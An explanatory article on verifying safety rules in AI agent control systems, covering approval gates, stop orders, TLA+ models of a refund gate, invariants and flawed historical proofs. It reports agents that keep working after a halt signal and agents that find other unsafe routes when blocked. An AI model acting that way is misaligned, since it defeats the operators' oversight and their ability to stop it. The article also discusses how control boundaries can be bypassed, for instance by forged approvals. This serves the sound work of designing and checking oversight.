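# Verifying safety rules in AI agent control systems: proof sketches, model checking and machine-checked proofs

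## What an agent control system is and what can be proved about it

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, a program that produces text, chooses operations for other software to carry out. The model requests each operation through a tool call, which gives the operation's name and details. To send an e-mail, for example, the model writes the message and the recipient's address, and conventional software sends it. The agent control system is the part of that software that decides which tool calls may run, collects a person's approval where a rule requires it, runs the permitted calls, and carries out stop orders. Because it is ordinary code that follows fixed rules, engineers can ask whether a rule such as "no payment without approval" holds in every situation the design allows. Their evidence ranges from a paragraph of argument to a proof in which a program has checked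 every inference.

### From a request to its effect

Definitions of "agent" vary. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses the term for any system whose language model selects and orders tool calls or smaller tasks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter definition to the 30 products it documents. Each must work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls towards a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, be able to change things on a computer, and handle varied tasks.

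Engineers often call everything around the language model the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* describes the harness as also managing the agent's memory and resuming interrupted work, so the agent control system is only the part that can permit, hold back or stop the agent's actions. This part differs a good deal between products. Some command-line agents in the index ask for confirmation before they edit a file or run a command, while some browser agents ask only before risky operations such as logging in or paying. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products, but found none for four others, all of which run autonomously.

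A rule can also be written in the prompt, the instructions that the language model reads. According to *Concordat* (2026), which describes a system for restricting tools to certain stages of a task, almost every deployed agent framework handles the order of tool calls this way and relies on the language model to comply. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports 120 trials in which one of six language models received a halt signal in the middle of a task. The agents stopped by themselves in 28 trials. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, and none of the other five models stopped in more than 5 of 20. When the researchers added a small program that read every tool result and ended the agent's loop as soon as the signal appeared, the agent stopped in all 120 trials. This second result is not evidence of how language models behave, because the program always ends the loop once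 it has seen the signal. That fixed behavior also makes it possible to prove things about the program. However, the program can only end the loop, so it does not affect an agent that runs tools elsewhere.

Conventional software can get the rule wrong too. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks, five of which can hold a tool call for approval before it runs. In all five, the pause suspended one branch of the agent's work while a tool call in a parallel branch went ahead, so a person who then clicked "reject" could be too late to prevent that call. The fault was in how the frameworks schedule parallel work, and the probes that exposed it used no language model. Such errors are easy to miss in testing because they appear only when two events happen in a particular order.

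### A state machine with one unpredictable participant

Nobody can list everything a language model might write next, but its control system has much less to keep track of. Suppose an assistant may send one e-mail for an office worker once a manager approves it. The control system stores three facts: where the e-mail stands (not drafted, waiting, rejected or sent), whether an approval is on record, and whether someone has given a stop order. A *state* is one combination of these facts, such as "waiting, no approval, no stop order", and there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. A *step* is a change of state during which nothing else can happen, such as the manager clicking "approve". A *run* is a sequence of states that begins in a starting state and in which each step leads to the next state. For example, the language model submits a draft, the manager approves it and the system sends it.

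A *state machine* is a description of the possible states, the starting states and the permitted steps. This one starts with nothing drafted, no approval and no stop order, and has five steps:

- The language model may submit a draft if there is none yet.
- The manager may approve a waiting draft that has no approval.
- The manager may reject such a draft.
- The system may send a waiting draft that has an approval, provided there is no stop order.
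- The worker may give a stop order at any time.

Under these rules, the system can reach ten of the sixteen combinations, which a reader can check by hand. The six it can't reach include both combinations in which the e-mail was sent with no approval on record. So "a sent e-mail has an approval" is an *invariant*, a condition that is true in every state the system can reach.

This description omits the wording of the e-mail because the rule does not depend on it. (A rule about recipients would add the address to the state and increase the number of combinations accordingly.) It also omits when and why the language model submits a draft. The state machine allows the model to submit one whenever no draft exists, and anything else the model writes, including a claim that the manager has already agreed, leaves the state unchanged. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, likewise recommends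 treating the language model's outputs as nondeterministic choices, which means that the rule must hold for every possible output.

This works because a real language model, whether careful, confused or manipulated by a malicious web page, can only produce runs that the description already includes. If a rule holds in all of them, it holds in whichever one occurs. Nobody needs to estimate how likely a bad request is, and replacing the language model with a newer one doesn't require a new proof. Khan models the human approver in the same way, as someone who may answer yes or no to any request at any moment. Khan concludes that the safety proof still holds if an operator later adds a program that automatically rejects requests left unanswered too long, because the proof already covers those rejections.

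The argument holds only if the description includes everything the language model can bring about. If the agent can edit the file that holds the approvals, a state machine in which only the manager approves does not describe the system correctly. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the host software intercepts every tool call and treats it as untrusted data. The agent cannot write approval records, and a user's confirmation is valid once, for one exact proposal. *Agenra* (2026) aims to block forbidden tool calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately, and states that this requires accurate descriptions of what each tool does, approvals that the agent cannot issue, and a checking program that it cannot modify. Its boundary separates objects inside a single Python process, so it would not contain an agent that could run arbitrary Python code there.

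### Safety and liveness

An invariant is a condition on single states, but many rules are about the order of events. For example, the state "sent, approved, stop order given" doesn't show whether the e-mail assistant broke the rule "nothing goes out after a stop order", because the worker may have given the stop order after the e-mail had gone. To check the rule, one has to examine the run or have the system store more information in its state, such as which event came first.

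Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard account of rules about runs. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends simply repeats its last state for ever) and a property as the set of runs that comply with it. A *safety property* is a claim that something bad never happens. What makes a property one of safety is that a violation occurs at an identifiable point and that nothing afterwards can repair it. In symbols, $P$ is a safety property if

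$$\forall \sigma \in S^{\omega}:\ \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \geq 0\ \ \forall \beta \in S^{\omega}:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Here $S^{\omega}$ is the set of infinite sequences of states, and $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ violates the property, then there is some $i$ for which $\sigma_i$ followed by any continuation $\beta$ also violates it.

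"No payment after a stop order" meets this definition. Suppose a manager gives the stop order at 10:00 and the agent pays an invoice at 10:05. The violation has then occurred, and getting the money back at noon does not undo it. A log that ends at 10:05 is enough to refute the claim.

A *liveness property* is a claim that something good eventually happens, and its mark is that no finite run is beyond remedy:

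$$\forall \alpha \in S^{*}\ \ \exists \beta \in S^{\omega}:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

where $S^{*}$ is the set of finite sequences. "A stop order eventually takes effect" is of this type. If the agent is still working at 10:05, the order may take effect at 10:06, or next week. However long the log, there is some continuation in which the system keeps its promise, so no log can refute it.

A guarantee that a system will eventually stop is of little use to an operator who has given a stop order. Adding a deadline makes the guarantee a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, provided the state includes a clock. For example, OpenAI's *Control Room*, which tracks and stops model workloads across the company's research infrastructure, halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Any output after that deadline is a violation at an identifiable point, which can be recorded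 in a log.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "an approved e-mail goes out exactly once" combines "it never goes out twice" with "it eventually goes out". Designers need both, because a control system that refuses every tool call breaks no safety rule about payments or e-mails but is useless. Proving safety involves finding an invariant, while proving liveness usually involves finding a quantity that keeps falling as the system runs and cannot fall for ever.

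Recent work on agents has concentrated on safety, partly because the people and language models involved may never respond. "Every request gets an answer" therefore fails unless one assumes that the approver eventually answers. Khan states the duties of a control system as four safety rules: no tool call that needs approval runs during the pause, a rejected call never runs, each call takes effect at most once, and nothing takes effect once the caller has seen the stop. These rules leave it to the approver whether a waiting request ever gets a decision. *TraceFix* (2026), which repairs the protocols by which several agents coordinate, omits liveness for a different reason. A reviewer may legitimately reject drafts forever, so requiring every run to finish would rule out a correct protocol. It does check that the agents never reach a deadlock, a state in which none of them can move. Alpern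 and Schneider list freedom from deadlock as a safety property, although it may sound like a liveness property.

### Three kinds of evidence

Once the rule is settled and the state machine is written down, there are three usual ways to support the claim that the state machine obeys the rule.

| Evidence | Who or what does the checking | Cases covered | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof sketch: an argument in prose, with steps left to the reader | Human readers | Whatever the argument deals with, often any number of requests | That the missing steps hold and the author overlooked no case |
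| Model checking: an automatic search of the model's states | A program, the model checker | Every state the model can reach within a bound, such as two requests or three agents | The model checker, and that larger numbers bring no new kind of failure |
| Machine-checked proof | A program that verifies each inference | Every case that meets the theorem's assumptions, with no bound on numbers if the theorem sets none | The proof checker and the assumptions |

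TLA+, designed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, is a language for describing state machines and their properties in mathematical notation. Its model checker, TLC, searches the reachable states of a finite TLA+ model for violations of those properties.

The third column of the table separates the two mechanical methods. *TraceFix* relies on TLC and states that the search is exhaustive within the chosen numbers of agents and messages, but that the guarantee is incomplete outside them. Khan uses TLC for small numbers of agent runs and requests, then covers any number with a machine-checked proof in TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+. Khan's search and proof start from the same description of the system, so neither would catch a mistake in that description.

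All three kinds of evidence share this weakness, because each applies to a description of the system under stated assumptions. Khan's proofs cover a model of the program that admits tool calls, and extensive testing connects that model to the running code. The proofs also assume that every tool call with an outside effect goes through that program, and that a recorded approval really came from the operator. *Agenra*'s formal results assume that tool calls arrive one at a time.

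This evidence doesn't show whether a tool call is a good idea. If the manager approves a foolish e-mail, the invariant still holds. *Concordat* gives the example of a hurried customer who tells the agent to stop asking and get on with it. That is not consent, but a language model trying to help may treat it as consent. If the control system lets the language model tick the "customer agreed" box, a proof that the box is ticked for every order does little to show that customers agreed. Blocking bad tool calls also doesn't ensure that agents complete their tasks. Dantas and colleagues report one study of agents on customer-service tasks in which the enforcement software blocked 94% of unsafe operations. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. No one has yet replicated that result.

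## Describing the protocol as a state machine and choosing its invariants

A control system usually starts as a few sentences of prose, which someone has to turn into a state machine before any checking can begin. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. Its engineers write that the language model proposes refunds, a clerk approves them, and a gate pays them after checking that there is no stop order. A supervisor can give a stop order at any time, and the gate must not pay a refund after that.

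This refund gate is invented, but companies run similar software. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes a production gateway that holds a risky tool call in a "pending approval" state until a person confirms it. That state survives a system restart.

### The refund gate in TLA+

Design 1, the engineers' first version, puts each request in one of five phases: idle, pending, approved, checked or done. Two more facts concern the gate as a whole. The variable `halted` records a stop order, and `late` becomes true if the gate pays a refund while halted. The whole model fits on a page:

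```
---- MODULE RefundGate ----
CONSTANT Requests
VARIABLES phase, halted, late

Init == /\ phase = [r \in Requests |-> "idle"]
        /\ halted = FALSE
        /\ late = FALSE

Propose(r) == /\ phase[r] = "idle"
              /\ phase' = [phase EXCEPT ![r] = "pending"]
              /\ UNCHANGED <<halted, late>>

Approve(r) == /\ phase[r] = "pending"
              /\ phase' = [phase EXCEPT ![r] = "approved"]
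              /\ UNCHANGED <<halted, late>>

Check(r) == /\ phase[r] = "approved"
            /\ ~halted
            /\ phase' = [phase EXCEPT ![r] = "checked"]
            /\ UNCHANGED <<halted, late>>

Pay(r) == /\ phase[r] = "checked"
          /\ phase' = [phase EXCEPT ![r] = "done"]
          /\ late' = (late \/ halted)
          /\ UNCHANGED halted

Halt == /\ ~halted
        /\ halted' = TRUE
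        /\ UNCHANGED <<phase, late>>

Next == \/ Halt
        \/ \E r \in Requests :
             Propose(r) \/ Approve(r) \/ Check(r) \/ Pay(r)

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_<<phase, halted, late>>

NeverLate == ~late
====
```

The symbols `/\`, `\/` and `~` mean "and", "or" and "not", and `==` introduces a definition. `Requests` is a set that the user fixes before running a check, for example a set of two requests. The `VARIABLES` line names the three parts of a state. `Init` describes the starting state, in which `phase` is a table with the entry "idle" for each request `r`, and `halted` and `late` are both false.

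Each of the next five definitions describes one kind of step by relating the states before and after it. A plain name such as `phase` stands for the value before the step, and a primed name such as `phase'` for the value after it. In `Propose(r)`, request `r` is idle before the step. Afterwards, the entry for `r` is "pending", the rest of the table is the same, and `halted` and `late` keep their values. The `UNCHANGED` line is needed because a formula, unlike a program instruction, allows any change it doesn't rule out. Without that line, a proposal could also cancel a stop order.

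`Approve(r)` has the same form. `Check(r)` adds the condition `~halted`, so it can happen only while there is no stop order. `Pay(r)` has no such condition. It sets `late` to true if `late` was already true or the gate is halted when payment happens. `Halt` is possible whenever the gate is not yet halted.

`Next` allows either a `Halt` step or, for some request `r` (`\E` means "there exists"), one of the other four steps. It does not fix their order, so the model includes every order that the conditions permit. `Spec` requires each run to begin in a state that satisfies `Init`, and every step (`[]` means "always") to either satisfy `Next` or leave all three variables unchanged. The last definition, `NeverLate`, is the invariant the engineers want. It is a claim about the runs and does not restrict them.

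The real gate doesn't need to store `late`, but the model does because, as with the e-mail assistant, the other variables don't show whether the payment or the stop order came first.

### What to keep in the state

A fact belongs in the state if the invariant or the condition of some step depends on it. For `NeverLate`, this excludes the customer's name, the conversation with the agent and the refund amount. Leaving them out reduces the work of checking. With $n$ requests, Design 1 has $4 \times 5^n$ combinations of values, which is 100 for two requests and about 39 million for ten. If each request also had one of 100 amounts, two requests would give a million combinations.

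To express the rule "the gate pays only the amount that the clerk approved", the model would need to include the amount and any step that can change it. Real products differ in what an approval covers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval during a run in 15 production systems, and in some products, including ChatGPT Actions, the approval is tied to the tool rather than to the literal command. An engineer modeling such a product cannot copy `phase[r] = "approved"` unchanged from the refund gate, because that line ties the approval to one request.

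Design 1 also has no step for rejecting a request. This invariant doesn't require one, because if the clerk rejects a request, the effect on payments is the same as if the clerk never decided on it. If rejected requests could come back for a second decision, the model would need a phase for them.

### How much happens in one step

Whether a model shows a race, meaning a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order, usually depends on where the modeler draws the boundaries between steps. If the engineers had written `Check` and `Pay` as one step, no stop order could have come between them, and `NeverLate` would have held in the model whatever the software did. Design 1 separates them because the software reads the stop flag and only then contacts the payment provider. The flaw in the design is that a stop order can arrive between those two actions.

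Splitting everything as finely as possible is safe but creates more states to check, so it helps to know when two steps can be merged. Two steps commute if they can happen in either order and lead to the same state either way. The modeler can usually merge an operation's two steps if one of them commutes with everything that could happen in between. `Propose` commutes with a stop order and with the steps of other requests, so merging it with `Approve` would not change whether `late` can become true. `Check` and `Pay` do not commute with a stop order. The stop order makes a later check impossible, and `late` becomes true if payment comes after the stop order but stays false if it comes before.

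Locks are another option. *The Specification Language TLA* (2016) gives a rule of thumb for treating a section of code as a single step, which applies when the program touches shared data only inside sections that cannot run at the same time. To apply this to the refund gate, the engineers would have to make the stop order wait for the same lock as the payment.

It is hard to say how often modelers wrongly treat several steps as one, but there is good evidence of this mistake in a specification of ZooKeeper, a widely used program that keeps a group of servers in agreement about shared data. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (Ouyang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examines what a server does when a new leader brings it up to date. The server updates a number that identifies the leader's term, logs outstanding transactions and sends a reply. The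 existing TLA+ specification treated all of this as one step, but the Java code does it in several steps that can be interrupted, and leaves the logging to a separate thread. After splitting such steps in the specification, the team found six severe bugs in ZooKeeper, whose code now includes the fixes. The team also inspected specifications of five other systems, including MongoDB and etcd, and found that they often left out concurrency within a single server.

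The finer model takes longer to check. Even before the split, TLC could not finish checking the ZooKeeper specification in ten days, with three servers, three transactions and up to three crashes and three network failures. Ouyang and colleagues therefore used fine steps only for the part under examination and coarse ones elsewhere. In one case they replaced eight steps with one but kept every variable through which that part of the system affects the rest.

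Under their rule for drawing boundaries, a step begins by reading something outside the thread, continues with private computation, and ends by writing something others can see. This works well for messages, which don't change after they arrive, but it needs care with a stop flag. If the refund gate kept the result of its check in private memory, the rule, read literally, would put reading the flag and paying in the same step, even though a supervisor can change the flag in between. The commuting test avoids this problem.

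`Pay` treats the gate's instruction and the movement of money as simultaneous, but a stop order might arrive after the gate sends the instruction and before the provider acts on it. The engineers' prose leaves unclear whether such a payment is late. In *Review request*, a post to the TLA+ mailing list about an agent that must recover from crashes, Farrokhi asks how best to model this boundary between an event that the system has saved and an outside effect that it can no longer take back. One of Farrokhi's proposed invariants is that recovery never erases an acknowledged effect, and that any correction appears as a separate compensating operation. Similarly, no step in Design 1 sets `late` back to false, even if the shop later recovers the money.

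### Who takes each step, and under what assumptions

*Chapter in Software Specification Methods* (2006) describes a run in TLA as a possible history of a universe that may contain the system, so a model can include steps by people and by other software. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) labels the steps in its models of agent protocols as protocol steps, which the standard permits; environment steps, which are unpredictable but not malicious, such as the expiry of a password token; or adversary steps, which represent stated powers of an attacker. When TLC finds a violation, a reader can tell from the labels whether it requires an attacker.

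In the refund gate, `Check` and `Pay` are protocol steps. `Propose`, `Approve` and `Halt` are environment steps, because the language model, the clerk and the supervisor decide when they happen. The specification needs no separate adversary step for a language model manipulated by a malicious e-mail, because `Propose` already allows a proposal for any idle request at any time. It does need one for an attacker who can write to the approval database, say `Forge(r)`, which would move a request from pending to approved without the clerk. The state after `Forge(r)` is identical to the state after a real approval, so no condition on the state distinguishes the two. To check that the gate pays only what the clerk approved, the engineers would have to record the clerk's decision in a variable separate from the phase.

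Other facts stay outside the model altogether, and the engineers should write them down next to it. For Design 1 the list includes at least these:

- Every refund goes through the gate, and the agent has no other access to the payment provider.
- Only the clerk can approve a request.
- The amount and the recipient stay the same after approval.
- The provider pays once for each `Pay` step.
- The gate's records survive a restart.
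- Nobody withdraws a stop order, since the model has no step that sets `halted` back to false.

If one of these assumptions is false, checking the model will not reveal it. Someone therefore has to be responsible for each one, but in practice often nobody is. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that followed *AgentRFC*, compiled 35 records of who was responsible for particular controls in four agent protocols and whether the published software enforced them. Apart from routine checks on message formats and sessions, only one control, an identity check, was both assigned to someone and enforced. No protocol took responsibility for the software that connects it to another.

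### Where invariants come from

`NeverLate` came directly from a sentence in the engineers' description. When the system follows a published protocol, invariants can also come from the standard, but whoever writes them must decide how much weight to give each text. *A2ABreak* (2026) uses only the binding rules of Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol for delegating work between agents, and examines whether attacks remain possible when everyone complies. Zheng and Zhang use a wider range of documents, rank binding text above data formats and example code, and record any conflict they cannot resolve as an ambiguity. For the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, they extracted 37 rules from eight documents.

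A standard can be silent on something that matters, so Zheng and Zhang also start from principles of their own. They wrote 11 of them as TLA+ invariants. Eight concern security:

- Agents prove their identity.
- Descriptions of tools are cryptographically tied to the agent that issued them.
- An agent delegates no more power than it has.
- Outside text cannot alter an agent's controlling instructions.
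- Sensitive operations need explicit consent.
- Every operation leaves an audit record.
- Errors lead to the most restrictive behavior.
- Credentials end when the session does.

The remaining three require well-formed messages, a complete description of the states a session can be in, and protections that still hold when someone connects two protocols.

Turning such a principle into a formula can change its meaning. The audit principle becomes `audit_count ≥ msg_count`, which a system could satisfy by logging one message twice and another not at all. The principle about credentials becomes

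$$\textit{session\_state}[s] = \text{“CLOSED”} \;\Rightarrow\; \textit{credentials}[s] = \text{“REVOKED”}$$

and here the step size matters again. If the software closes a session and revokes the credential a moment later, the invariant fails in the state between the two. The designer can reverse the order, or decide that the moment is harmless and choose a weaker invariant, but either way the decision is about the system and not just about notation.

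Because the principles are their own, Zheng and Zhang label each failed check by what the standard requires. A failure breaches the standard only if the text contains a mandatory rule ("must"). If the text only recommends the protection ("should"), the failure is a gap in good practice. If the standard doesn't mention the matter, the failure is a gap in the design. A further label covers cases where a whole layer of the protocol is underspecified. They report, for example, that MCP requires servers to clean tool output but that the official software development kit (SDK), the code library developers build on, did not do so, which is a breach. A2A set no limit on how far an agent may pass on delegated powers, so a failure there is a reason to propose a new rule.

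TLC checked five protocols against 11 principles and found 33 violations. Zheng and Zhang also built five models in which two protocols, or two instances of one protocol, share a connecting component. In these models, TLC found violations of 20 of the 21 invariants. Analyzing each protocol alone would have revealed none of those 20. In one pattern, an operation that needs consent under one protocol goes through another protocol that does not represent consent.

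Some of the 53 violations are missing protections that the standard never promised, and others might be faults in the model, so they should not all be counted as security holes. Zheng and Zhang have one label for violations that arise only because the model contains an unsupported assumption, and another for those that arise because the source text is ambiguous. The least mature of the five protocols, known only from a white paper, had the highest proportion of violations due to ambiguity. The models have only two or three agents and two capabilities, so a check that passed covers only systems of that size.

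To separate real faults from artefacts of the model, *AgentRFC* replays counterexamples against real software. A small adapter for each protocol translates the model's step names into SDK calls. The replay program makes these calls in the counterexample's order, then tests whether the same invariant fails in the running software. *AgentRFC* reports 42 tests of this stage, some of which inspect source code for missing protections instead of running it. The later study by Zheng and colleagues has 80 tests and a revised list of 35 findings in individual protocols, of which the tests confirmed 12. One finding in MCP did not reproduce because the web transport, which the model had left out, made up for a gap in the session rules.

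The later study also found failures in 30 of 43 invariants for combined protocols, a much lower rate than 20 of 21. This may be partly because the new list includes 12 invariants of a different type, which check, for example, that the connecting component doesn't report an authentication that never took place. The rate depends on which invariants the analyst chooses, and Zheng and colleagues warn against reading their results as estimates of how common such problems are.

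### Properties of tasks and their progress

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) starts from the workflow rather than from attacks. It models a host agent, which splits a user's request into sub-tasks and assigns them to tools or other agents, and the life cycle of each sub-task, which has 11 states such as "ready", "in progress" and "failed". The paper states 16 properties of the host agent and 14 of the life cycle in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what always or eventually happens.

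Many of the 30 properties are not invariants. Of the 16 host-agent properties, Allegrini and colleagues label six as liveness and five as safety. The first on the list is that every user request eventually gets a response. Others translate directly into conditions on a state. One is that the host agent may call an outside tool or agent only if it has passed validation. Another is that a sub-task may be "completed" only if its previous state was "in progress", so the model must record the previous state, much as Design 1 records a late payment.

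Allegrini and colleagues acknowledge that the validation property assumes a validation module that works correctly. The invariant guarantees that the host agent consults the module's result, so checking the invariant would catch a route around the module but not a malicious tool that the module had accepted. *AgentRFC*'s principles about identity and tool descriptions state some of what such a module would have to establish.

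Writing many properties side by side also risks conflicts between them. In this framework, a sub-task may start only when all the sub-tasks it depends on have completed, and the host agent may reply to the user only after every sub-task has started. If a sub-task fails permanently, any sub-task that depends on it can never start, so the host agent is never allowed to reply, although the first property on the list requires a reply. Replanning without the failed sub-task would remove the conflict, but the properties do not require it. A model checker would find this conflict quickly. Allegrini and colleagues leave model checking to future work, so their list is better used as a set of candidates than as a tested specification.

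### Rules that resist

The shop's owner would probably most like to know that every refund was deserved, but that depends on what happened to the parcel, which the gate doesn't record. The engineers could add a variable `deserved[r]`, but some step would have to set it, and the invariant would then show only that whoever took that step judged the refund deserved. They would do better to use narrower conditions that the shop's records can settle: the order exists, the refund is no larger than the price, and nobody has refunded the same item before. A refund can meet all these conditions even if the customer lied about the item being broken.

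Purpose is similarly hard to represent in the state. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* points out that the same operation can be legitimate or a violation, depending on who ordered it and whether it serves that person's objective. A control system can store who gave an order, but whether a tool call serves the objective is a question of meaning, so a person or another language model has to judge it before the system can add the answer to the state.

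"The text of a web page did not influence this payment" is not an invariant, because an invariant is checked on one state at a time. Influence means that the payment would have been different if the page had been different, so checking it requires comparing two runs. A common substitute is to mark the agent's memory as tainted once it has read outside text, and to forbid sensitive tool calls from then on unless a person approves them. This rule is an invariant that a model checker can handle, but it also stops a refund agent that has opened the customer's e-mail from issuing a refund without approval, even if the e-mail had no influence on the refund.

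## Writing a proof sketch and knowing what it is worth

Once the refund gate is written as a state machine, its engineers can write a proof sketch for an invariant. This needs no special tools, but it is easy to get wrong. Expert designers have made serious mistakes in published arguments that important protocols are correct, and some of these mistakes went unnoticed for years.

### Going through every step

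To argue that a condition is an invariant, the writer first shows that it is true in every starting state. Then, for each kind of step, the writer assumes the condition is true before the step and shows that it is still true afterwards. Every run begins in a starting state and proceeds by these steps, so the condition stays true however long the run is.

A modest claim about Design 1 illustrates the method: if the gate has made a late payment, there is a stop order (`late => halted`).

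- At the start `late` is false, so there is nothing to show.
- `Propose`, `Approve` and `Check` change neither variable.
- `Halt` makes `halted` true, so the claim is true after it.
- `Pay(r)` leaves `halted` alone. Afterwards `late` is true only if it was true before or if `halted` is true. If `late` was true before, then `halted` was true as well, by assumption.

The argument is about a single request `r` and does not depend on how many others there are, so it holds for any number of requests.

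### A persuasive mistake

The engineers' real goal is `NeverLate`, and they argue for it as follows: "Paying requires a check, the check requires that the system is not halted, so nothing is paid after a halt."

Both premises are true, but the conclusion after "so" does not follow from them. It requires `halted` to be false at the moment of payment. The check only establishes that `halted` was false when the check ran, and nothing in Design 1 keeps it false in between.

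`Pay` is the only step that can change `late`, and it leaves `late` false only if `halted` is false. The engineers therefore also need to show that there is no stop order while any request is in the phase "checked". This is true at the start, when every request is idle, and four of the five kinds of step preserve it. The fifth, `Halt`, does not, because a supervisor can give a stop order while a checked request is waiting for payment. Such a failure doesn't always mean that the design is wrong, because the state that causes it might be unreachable. In Design 1 that state is reachable, and a model checker will print a run that leads to it.

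That sentence contains three common faults in proof sketches. It omits a step, `Halt`. It treats `Check` and `Pay` as one step, the same mistake that Ouyang and colleagues found in the ZooKeeper specification. It also relies on a lemma, an intermediate claim that needs its own proof, but this lemma is unproved and false.

Another common fault is an unstated assumption about the environment. Suppose supervisors at the shop give stop orders only at night, when the gate is idle. The engineers' conclusion would then be true in practice until someone changed the schedule, and nobody reading the sketch would know that the schedule mattered. Writing the assumption down makes it much less dangerous. *Agenra* assumes that tool calls arrive one at a time, and a reader who knows this can see that its formal results don't cover the parallel tool calls in Khan's tests.

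### Structured proofs on paper

Lamport, the designer of TLA+, devised a way of laying out hand proofs that makes gaps easier to see. Akhiani, Doligez and colleagues (1999), in *TLA+ Verification of Cache-Coherence Protocols*, describe it. Each statement has a number, and its proof is a list of smaller numbered statements, each with a proof of its own. The writer stops dividing when a short paragraph of ordinary reasoning is enough. More levels give more rigor and cost more work. For `NeverLate`, the layout looks like this:

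```
NeverLate is true in every reachable state of Design 1.
1. It is true at the start.
   Proof: Init makes late false.
2. If it is true before a step, it is true after the step.
   2.1  Case Propose, Approve, Check or Halt.
        Proof: these steps leave late unchanged.
   2.2  Case Pay(r).
        2.2.1  Before the step, r is in phase "checked".
               Proof: this is a condition of Pay(r).
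        2.2.2  If a request is in phase "checked", halted is false.
               Proof: ?
        2.2.3  After the step, late is false.
               Proof: by 2.2.1, 2.2.2 and the definition of Pay.
```

The question mark at 2.2.2 is hard to overlook. The layout doesn't check anything, so a careless writer could still put a bad reason there, but a reviewer would know exactly which statement to challenge.

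Akhiani and colleagues used this method on a multiprocessor that Compaq was building around its Alpha EV6 chip. Each processor keeps its own copies of the data it uses most, and a cache-coherence protocol keeps the copies consistent. One of the designers had sketched an argument that a certain ordering of reads and writes could never contain a loop. The team expanded the sketch into about 350 lines of structured proof, up to eight levels deep.

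This proof was an argument about whole runs, like the engineers' sentence about the refund gate. Akhiani and colleagues consider such proofs notoriously error-prone, so they wrote a second proof that goes from one state to the next. It needed a 35-line invariant and about 550 lines of argument, and writing it was extremely difficult even though one team member had over 20 years' experience with proofs of this kind. The team also discovered that the protocol allowed behavior that the official rules for Alpha memory forbade. Compaq decided the rules were at fault and changed them.

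These proofs dealt with a simplified version of the protocol. The detailed version was too large to prove completely, so the team chose the two parts of its invariant most likely to reveal an error. One proof ran to about 2,000 lines and 13 levels. The team gave up halfway through the other because they thought another error too unlikely to justify the effort. The work on these two parts took about seven person-months and uncovered one bug, a wrong entry in a table. The simplest run that shows the bug involves four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages. Akhiani and colleagues believed that testing would almost certainly have missed it, and that any realistic model containing it would have had too many states for the model checkers of the 1990s to search.

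They had expected to find more. They attributed the low number to the designers' skill and to their own late start, about two years after design began.

### Published arguments that turned out to be wrong

One of the best-documented failures comes from Lamport's own work. Some aircraft run several copies of their flight-control computer and let them vote, which requires the computers' clocks to agree closely. A broken clock can make this difficult by showing different times to different computers. Lamport and Melliar-Smith published an algorithm in which each computer regularly compares its clock with the others, treats any difference of $\Delta$ or more as zero, and adjusts its clock by the average difference.

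Rushby and von Henke (1993), in *Formal Verification of Algorithms for Critical Systems*, give a short sketch of why this works. Suppose that $m$ of the $n$ computers are faulty, that good clocks are at most $\delta$ apart, and that a computer can misread another's clock by at most $\varepsilon$. Two good computers' estimates of a good clock differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, and their estimates of a faulty clock by at most $\delta + 2\Delta$. Their averages therefore differ by at most

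$$\frac{(n-m)\,2\varepsilon + m(\delta + 2\Delta)}{n}$$

This is no more than $\delta$, so the clocks stay together, provided that

$$\delta \geq 2\varepsilon + \frac{2m\Delta}{n-m}$$

The sketch treats the adjustments as simultaneous and instantaneous, and it ignores the drift of the clocks between them. Once the proof includes these details, the condition becomes

$$\delta \geq 2(\varepsilon + \rho S) + \frac{2m\Delta}{n-m} + \frac{n\rho R}{n-m} + \frac{n\rho\Sigma}{n-m} + \rho\Delta$$

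where $\rho$ is the maximum rate of drift, $R$ the time between adjustments, $S$ the time that the procedure takes, and $\Sigma$ the limit on the size of an adjustment. The sketch explains the algorithm well, but an engineer who took the bound on $\delta$ from it would promise closer agreement than the clocks can deliver.

Lamport and Melliar-Smith's published proof was far more detailed than this sketch. Rushby and von Henke still could not convince themselves of every detail after several days of study, so in 1988 they checked it by machine. They found that four of the proof's five lemmas were false or otherwise flawed, and that the main induction was wrong. The induction needed the difference between two clocks to be strictly less than $\delta$, but its central step showed only that the difference was approximately less than $\delta$. Lamport and Melliar-Smith had used approximations to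 simplify the calculations. Removing the approximations made the proof both correct and simpler. The algorithm still worked, but under slightly different assumptions and parameter limits, which matter to anyone building the hardware.

The Chord protocol itself was wrong. First published in 2001, it spreads data over many computers arranged in a ring. Each computer keeps a pointer to the next one and at least one backup pointer to a computer further along. The designers advertised "provable correctness", meaning that the ring would eventually repair itself after computers joined or failed. According to *Lightweight Modeling in Promela/Spin and Alloy* (Zave, 2010), the only proof covered computers joining and left out failures.

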